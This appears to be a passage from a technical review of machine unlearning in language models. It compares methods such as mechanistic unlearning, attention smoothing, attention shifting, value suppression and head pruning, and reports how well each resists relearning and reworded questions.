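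Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether it damages other abilities and whether retraining reverses it. After a single round of unlearning, they usually saw limited damage that retraining largely repaired. Repeated rounds could make a model collapse, and although retraining sometimes restored it, the loss was sometimes permanent. Unlearning aims to permanently remove only the chosen knowledge, which they found very hard to achieve, with one apparent exception.

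Many of these tests retrained the model on the material it was meant to forget, which may simply have taught it again. Xu and colleagues also recovered performance by training on unrelated text, though more slowly, which is better evidence that the model had kept the knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising keywords in the prompt can recover supposedly forgotten knowledge without retraining, while methods that prevent this tend to disrupt the model's handling of the whole prompt.

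### Why training on other facts can bring one back

Researchers can watch this recovery in the weights of a network small enough to interpret. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical rules, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Each rule leaves a visible pattern in the first layer's weights. The researchers made the networks forget one rule, then retrained them for up to 60 passes through data about only the other rules.

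After gradient ascent, the networks no longer recognised the unwanted rule, but the direction of the weights encoding it had barely changed. Retraining on the other rules restored recognition to at least 80% in 46% of runs. When the rule had instead been removed by subtracting the weight changes produced by extra training on it, retraining reached that level in 83% of runs. In both cases, the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original unlearning, which suggests that retraining reversed the change rather than disturbing it at random.

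A third method trained a student network to copy the original using only data about the other rules. The student encoded the rules in a new way, and retraining it on the other rules never brought back the missing rule. These networks have no attention and store logical rules, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. They do show how a fact can return without being retaught if unlearning has suppressed many facts in a similar way.

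*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a related explanation for language models. It finds that unlearning mainly changes the directions in which hidden states vary most, and that retraining easily restores these. Unlearning that targets directions in which they vary less was harder to reverse.

### Training the layers that look facts up

If unlearning fails because it suppresses an answer late in the network, training the earlier layers that retrieve the fact might work better. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes from a dataset of 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. They also trained on the other athletes and ordinary text to limit side effects.

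To find the fact-lookup layers, the researchers trained a probe after each layer to identify the athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other models, so they trained only the MLP layers in those ranges. For comparison, they trained the same number of parameters in components chosen by output tracing, which measures how much a component affects the final answer. Their tracing methods were causal tracing and a faster approximation, attribution patching.

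Output tracing can favour components that extract a fact over those that look it up. For one set of CounterFact facts, the components chosen by attribution patching included 50% of the parameters in the extraction heads but only 9% of those in the lookup layers. The corresponding figures for causal tracing were 30% and 36%.

All the main approaches taught the models the new sports when the researchers used the training prompt. They differed when the same question appeared in multiple-choice form. Models with trained lookup layers gave the new sport more often than the others, by a margin of over 40 percentage points. In a related experiment, the researchers made models forget that any of the basketball players played basketball. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport:

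| Trained components | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

With attribution patching, the models lost every answer in one format and kept most of them in another. This fits rerouting better than erasure.

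Probes trained on other athletes gave a similar result when applied to the edited ones. After edits guided by output tracing, the early layers still revealed the old sport in almost every case. After edits to the lookup layers, the old sport was much harder to read, and the new one appeared earlier.

In the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained each model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by output tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports is right about a third of the time, so chance may account for part of the 63%. The 20% is below chance, presumably because the model still tended to give the wrong sport it had learned.

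These results qualify the claim that localisation is useless for editing. Hase and colleagues had shown that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will succeed, and Guo and colleagues also found it a poor guide. But locating the stage at which a fact enters the hidden states did help when edits had to survive a new question format and retraining as well as change one answer. Edits that looked equally good on the original prompt differed on these tests.

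Training the lookup layers had a smaller advantage over simpler alternatives. In the relearning test, training the whole model, all its MLP layers or even a random selection of components was competitive with it. The finding is therefore partly that output tracing picked unusually bad places to train. The researchers also saw that attention heads after layer 2 affected how readable the sport was, but left them out because earlier work had assigned lookup mainly to MLP layers. The experiment therefore can't show whether training those heads would have removed the facts as well.

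The sports result is also limited because there are only three possible answers, so a model can improve by learning which ones to avoid. CounterFact has more varied answers, and targeting the lookup layers again worked best on its multiple-choice questions. But in the relearning test, no more than 7% of the CounterFact facts returned under any method. Guo and colleagues think the retraining was too weak to be informative. Relearning one fact may do little to restore an unrelated fact of a different kind, so the low figures don't prove that every method had erased the facts.

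### Unlearning facts in known weights

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the models stored the facts, whereas in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the locations in advance. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and taught the people's personal details to OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. Training on text about each group could update only a separate, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

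Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but they largely missed the weights that stored them, and attacks could bring the details back. Confining a simple gradient-based method to those weights erased the details much more thoroughly and made them harder to recover with these attacks. Accurately locating where details are stored can therefore improve unlearning, although this test relied on knowing which weights stored them, and nobody knows that for an ordinary model.

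The eligible weights included attention matrices as well as MLP layers, so the details were not confined to the MLP layers, where fact lookup usually happens. The experiment supports training whichever weights hold a fact, and gives no reason to assume that they are all in MLP layers.

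## Flattening attention to make a model forget

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Un-learning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) flatten the attention patterns in a frozen copy of a model until the copy becomes vague about facts but still writes fluently. They then train the original model to imitate the copy on the material to be forgotten. Most unlearning methods instead specify what a model should stop saying and let training find a change in the weights that achieves this.

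The copy's weights never change, so it still stores the facts but fails to retrieve them. The trained model uses ordinary attention and has new weights, so only further tests can show whether it has lost the facts.

### A copy with flatter attention

The copy uses the standard attention formula with one extra number, the temperature τ:

Attention(Q, K, V; τ) = softmax(QKᵀ/(τ√d)) V

A temperature of 1 gives ordinary attention. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the scores, which makes the weights more even. Zare Zade and colleagues normally apply the same temperature to every head in every layer.

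Suppose a head at the end of "The Space Needle is in the city of" draws on only four tokens, with these scores after division by √d:

| Token | Score | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Needle" | 4 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| "Space" | 2 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| "city" | 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| "of" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The order of the weights stays the same, but "Needle" now has 2.4 times the weight of "Space" instead of 7.4 times. At very high temperatures, all four weights approach 0.25, so the head's output approaches the plain average of its values.

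The researchers tested the effect on answers using the TOFU questions about invented authors, and had GPT-4o mark the words that carry the facts. As the temperature rose, the copy gave these words much lower probabilities, while the probabilities of words such as "is" and "the" fell far less. This makes sense, because "in" is likely to follow "was born" whatever the birthplace. Above a temperature of about 4, the copy almost always produced gibberish. Useful temperatures were usually between 2 and 3, and the researchers chose 2.3 for TOFU.

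They also offer a proof that a suitable temperature exists. They assume that a factual word depends on a few positions whose values support it, whereas a grammatical word depends on a broad mixture. From this they derive that a high enough temperature removes the fact and a low enough one preserves fluency. However, their assumptions don't guarantee that a single temperature does both, and the evidence that one can comes from the experiments.

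### Training the model to imitate the copy

For a question x with an answer of T tokens, the forgetting loss is

L = (1/T) Σₜ KL(p_copy(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_model(· | x, y₍<t₎))

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t, and each p is a set of probabilities for the next token. KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the copy's, and it is zero when they match. Training therefore has a definite target, which gradient ascent lacks. A second loss preserves the model's behaviour on other material.

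In TOFU's forget10 task, a version of Llama 2 7B that has learned about all 200 authors must forget 20 of them. These are the results when each method also trains on the text to keep:

| Method | Forgetting score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 3.19 | 75.85 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 50.29 |
| Negative preference optimization | 73.04 | 56.58 |
| Maximising entropy | 45.95 | 73.36 |
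| Attention smoothing | 78.72 | 73.82 |

Attention smoothing has the best forgetting score and loses only two points of utility. But the forgetting score also rewards fluency, because one of its five measures is the variety of words in the answer. The score is the harmonic mean of these measures, so a single low one makes the whole score low. Gradient difference scored almost zero because the model repeated words such as "full", even though it no longer gave the right answers.

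The same problem affects the comparison with maximising entropy, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Its answers overlapped with the right ones by 4%, compared with 35% after attention smoothing, and 0.7% of them implied the right answer, compared with 8.3%. Some of the extra overlap is harmless, since a fluent answer tends to repeat the question. Still, attention smoothing revealed more, and it won on the combined score largely because its answers were readable.

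After attention smoothing, the model typically replaces one name with another. When asked which author was born in Astana on 7 February 1952, it answered "Yevgeny Grinch" instead of "Nikolai Abilov", the answer expected before smoothing. When Zare Zade and colleagues also trained the model to decline such questions, the forgetting score rose to 86.94. They take this as a sign that smoothing removes knowledge that remains after refusal training. However, a model can score well on this test by declining to answer, even if it still holds the fact.

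The facts in TOFU are recent additions to the model. A harder test used real people whom Llama 3 8B had already learned about. The forgetting score rose from 36.83 to 79.60, and utility on questions about comparable people fell from 61.38 to 55.76. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 75.5% to 68.8%, so the training also affected abilities unrelated to those people.

### Smoothing only layers 6 to 8

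The copy needs flatter attention in only some of its layers. When the researchers smoothed only layers 6 to 8, the trained model reached a forgetting score of 77.14 and a utility score of 71.64 on forget10, almost the same as before. In a separate test at a temperature of 3, they smoothed one layer at a time, and factual words became clearly less probable when that layer was between 3 and 8.

Zare Zade and colleagues say this matches earlier findings that shallow layers largely store factual knowledge. The location agrees, but smoothing doesn't show that attention in these layers holds the facts. Flatter attention may only have disrupted the lookup, as in the earlier example where an intact MLP layer returned "London".

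The smoothed layers also belong to the copy. They needn't be the layers that change when the model learns to imitate it.

### What changes in the trained model

The trained model could match the copy perfectly without losing any facts. Dividing every query by 2.3 has the same effect on the scores as a temperature of 2.3, so training could shrink the query matrices and leave everything else alone. But this would make the model vague about all the other authors too, and the second loss penalises that. Training has to find a change that affects the 20 authors and largely spares the rest. For example, it could:

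- teach heads to draw less on those authors' names;
- suppress the late MLP memories that promote the answers;
- overwrite the facts themselves.

As with gradient difference, the forgetting loss doesn't favour one of these changes over another if they lead to the same output.

Another version of the method trains a model's MLPs to reproduce the effect of flatter attention, leaving the attention matrices unchanged. To remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the researchers trained the model's hidden states at layer 7 to match those of the smoothed copy, updating only the MLPs in layers 5 to 7. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 32.1% on the WMDP biology questions and from 44.8% to 31.7% on the computer security questions, but by only one point on MMLU, the general exam.

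This doesn't show that the MLP layers lost the facts, either. RMU also trains hidden states towards a new target, and retraining on other facts largely reversed its effect.

### Forgetting books and news

Zare Zade and colleagues report no relearning test and no comparison of the weights before and after training. The best clue comes from MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, because it includes a model retrained without that text. The table shows attention smoothing with ordinary training on the text to keep:

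| Measure | Books: before | Books: after | Books: retrained | News: before | News: after | News: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | 99.7 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 57.9 | 8.3 | 20.2 |
| Answers about text to forget | 47.1 | 19.0 | 30.3 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 32.8 |
| Membership leakage | −57.3 | −52.3 | 0 | −99.8 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Answers about text to keep | 69.1 | 58.9 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 46.2 | 56.0 |

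The model almost stopped reciting the books. Its recall score of 4.9 was lower than that of the retrained model, which can still match some passages by chance or by guessing common phrases. A model that had only forgotten the books should score about 14, so the lower score suggests that training actively suppressed the text.

Membership leakage measures how well an attacker can tell whether a passage was in the training data. The attack looks at the least probable words in each passage, because a model rarely gives very low probabilities to words in text it has memorised. The score is

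leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a passage from the books above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. If the retrained model's AUC were 0.5, the original model's would be 0.21 and the unlearned model's 0.24. An attacker could then reverse the ranking and order 79% of pairs correctly before unlearning and 76% afterwards.

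The unlearned model therefore no longer reproduces the books, but its probabilities still show that it was trained on them. This is good evidence that it differs from a model never trained on them, but weaker evidence that it retains particular facts, because traces of an author's style or favourite phrases could also reveal the training text.

The method doesn't always leave such traces. On news, the leakage score went past zero to 22.8, which means the attack ranked the passages the other way round. This is possibly because the researchers gave the forgetting loss a weight of 0.4 on news and only 0.001 on books. But the model still answered questions about the forgotten news better than the retrained model did.

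A relearning test that split the 20 forgotten TOFU authors into two groups would be more direct. Researchers could also restore the original attention matrices in the unlearned model while keeping its new MLP layers. If the model then produced the right names, those MLP layers must still support them, and the training would mainly have changed how attention routes information.

### Training heads to look away from facts

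Attention smoothing uses flatter patterns only to produce a target output. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, train the attention patterns themselves. Their method, Attention Shifting, teaches a model to draw less on the words that carry facts. For each head, the target weight on word j is

âⱼ = aⱼ(1 − λIⱼ) / Σₖ aₖ(1 − λIₖ)

Here aⱼ is the original weight, and Iⱼ is 1 for a fact-bearing word and 0 for any other. In TOFU, the fact-bearing words are mostly nouns, names and verbs. With λ at 0.99, the calculation is the same as in PASTA, except that it scales down the fact-bearing words instead of the rest of the prompt. If fact-bearing words originally had 90% of a head's attention, their target share would be about 8%.

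The researchers freeze the model and train small sets of added weights, called adapters, on its queries and keys. On text whose content the model should retain, they train the adapters to slightly increase attention to the important words.

After the model had unlearned five TOFU authors, its answers about them overlapped with the correct ones by 16%. Accuracy on other invented authors rose from 70% to 76%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell from 83% to 80%. The model tended to reply "Nobody knows" or "blank" instead of inventing a name, so it scored only 0.17 on a measure of similarity to a retrained model, where another method scored 0.89. Tan and colleagues consider this acceptable because they prefer an empty answer to a false one.

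The model's answers depended on the strength of the suppression. With λ at 0.2, overlap with the right answers fell by 69%, but 62% of the responses contained plausible false information. With λ at 0.99, overlap fell by 99% and the false information disappeared. Tan and colleagues suggest that weaker suppression flattens attention, which leaves the model without a clear focus and leads it to make things up. This could also explain "Yevgeny Grinch". Tan and colleagues count this kind of answer as a hallucination, while Zare Zade and colleagues count it as a fluent answer with the fact removed.

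Moving the adapters shows that the query and key matrices aren't essential to the result:

| Place of the adapters | Change in accuracy, facts to forget | Change in accuracy, facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | −98.8% | −1.6% |
| Values | −97.9% | −1.8% |
| Attention output | −58.2% | −20.4% |

An adapter on the values changes what the heads output, and it can affect attention patterns only in later layers. The success of Attention Shifting is therefore poor evidence that a model must shift attention away from a fact to stop generating it.

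The facts survive in the frozen weights, since removing the adapters restores the original model. Tan and colleagues describe the result as behavioural suppression and accept that traces may remain in the hidden states. They also warn that later training can partly reverse earlier unlearning if the text the model should retain is too similar to the text it was made to forget. This is similar to a relearning test, but they don't measure how many facts return without being included in the later training.

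### Emptying the values

*SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) aims to make models that answer questions about images forget some facts about a person, such as an occupation or date of birth, while keeping others, such as a hobby. It argues for suppressing the values and leaving the attention pattern alone, since a head that has learned not to attend to a word can still read that word's value if something redirects its attention.

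They train adapters on the value matrices of every layer. On facts to forget, the loss is

L = −(loss on the text) + (average squared size of the values)

The first part makes the original text less probable, and the second pushes the values towards zero. On facts to keep, the model is trained normally and its values are held close to the original model's.

They also tried the same approach with keys in place of values. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with images, these are the percentages of correct answers:

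| Questions | Original model | Keys suppressed | Values suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forget, multiple choice | 69.7 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| To forget, fill in the blank | 28.2 | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| To keep, multiple choice | 43.8 | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| To keep, fill in the blank | 29.6 | 5.5 | 28.0 |
| To forget, reworded and with altered images | 50.2 | 49.3 | 44.4 |

Both methods removed most of the targeted multiple-choice answers, but suppressing values did much less damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep. Attention maps from the last two layers looked nearly the same before and after value suppression, so a model can stop giving an answer while the heads in those layers attend to almost the same places.

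The last row is the best evidence about stored knowledge. Value suppression lowered accuracy by almost 50 points on the original questions, but by less than six when the researchers reworded the questions and altered the faces. Much of the information was apparently still available by another route, as rerouting predicts. The gap was smaller in other settings. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy on the altered questions fell from 45.6% to 28.0%, close to the 27.7% on the original ones.

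Small values also don't explain the forgetting by themselves. When Goh and colleagues trained LLaVA without the loss term that makes the original text less probable, it still answered 64.4% of the targeted multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 57.4% when they removed the term that shrinks the values instead. With both terms, it answered 20.1% correctly.

The order of the input also gives reason to doubt that training can simply erase what the values store. If the image comes before the question, as it usually does in LLaVA, the values at the image's positions are the same whichever question follows, so the model can't erase them for a question about an occupation and keep them for one about a hobby. Any selective change has to act later, once the model has read the question. Goh and colleagues don't assume that the values alone store the information.

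### Removing heads that a model can do without

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, reduced recitation without training the model on anything it should forget. They looked for attention heads that GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models could do without on ordinary text. They froze the weights, gave each head an on-off switch and trained the switches to minimise

max(0, loss with heads removed − original loss) + 0.0001 × (number of active heads)

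The sum used for the second term is a smooth approximation of that number, since training needs gradual changes.

They then tested passages the models had memorised. A passage counted as recited if the model, given its first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, produced the same number of following tokens without a mistake. In GPT-2 XL, removing 729 of the 1,200 heads cut the number of recited passages from 5,590 to 315 in the 16-token test. The model's perplexity on WikiText, the text used to choose the heads, improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

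Choosing heads with a different text collection, LAMBADA, produced a different set of 558 heads, and removing them left 1,334 recited passages. Across all models, tests and sets of heads, recitation fell by 44% to 94%. Removing random sets of the same size often reduced recitation about as much, but it ruined the models' predictions. For example, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose to 146.82. The choice of heads therefore mattered mainly for keeping the model usable.

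Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads. Their results are evidence against a small group of heads holding the passages, but the test is very easy to fail. A model that predicted each token correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 16 tokens without a mistake only 44% of the time. A slight disturbance anywhere could therefore end a recitation even if the weights still contained the whole passage.

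The confidence scores fit this explanation. The gap between GPT-2 XL's two highest logits fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. The gap was still larger on memorised text, but a much smaller change in the logits could now alter which token ranked first.

Removing heads also made the remaining ones attend less sharply. Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, and its average on memorised text rose from 1.27 to 3.53 per head in GPT-2 XL. The removal of sharp heads can't fully explain this rise, because the 471 remaining heads had a combined entropy of 1,664, more than the 1,528 of all 1,200 heads before pruning. The remaining heads probably changed because they received different hidden states from earlier layers. Pruning therefore had a side effect similar to raising the temperature, although the researchers didn't test whether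 this caused the drop in recitation.

The model's weights are unchanged, and switching the heads back on restores the recitations, so Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call the method a mitigation rather than unlearning. They didn't examine what the MLP layers still held, or ask the pruned models questions about the passages. Those questions matter because a model can lose much of its ability to recite a text and still answer questions about it. In the MUSE news test, attention smoothing cut verbatim recall by 86%, but the score for answering questions about the same articles fell by only a quarter.
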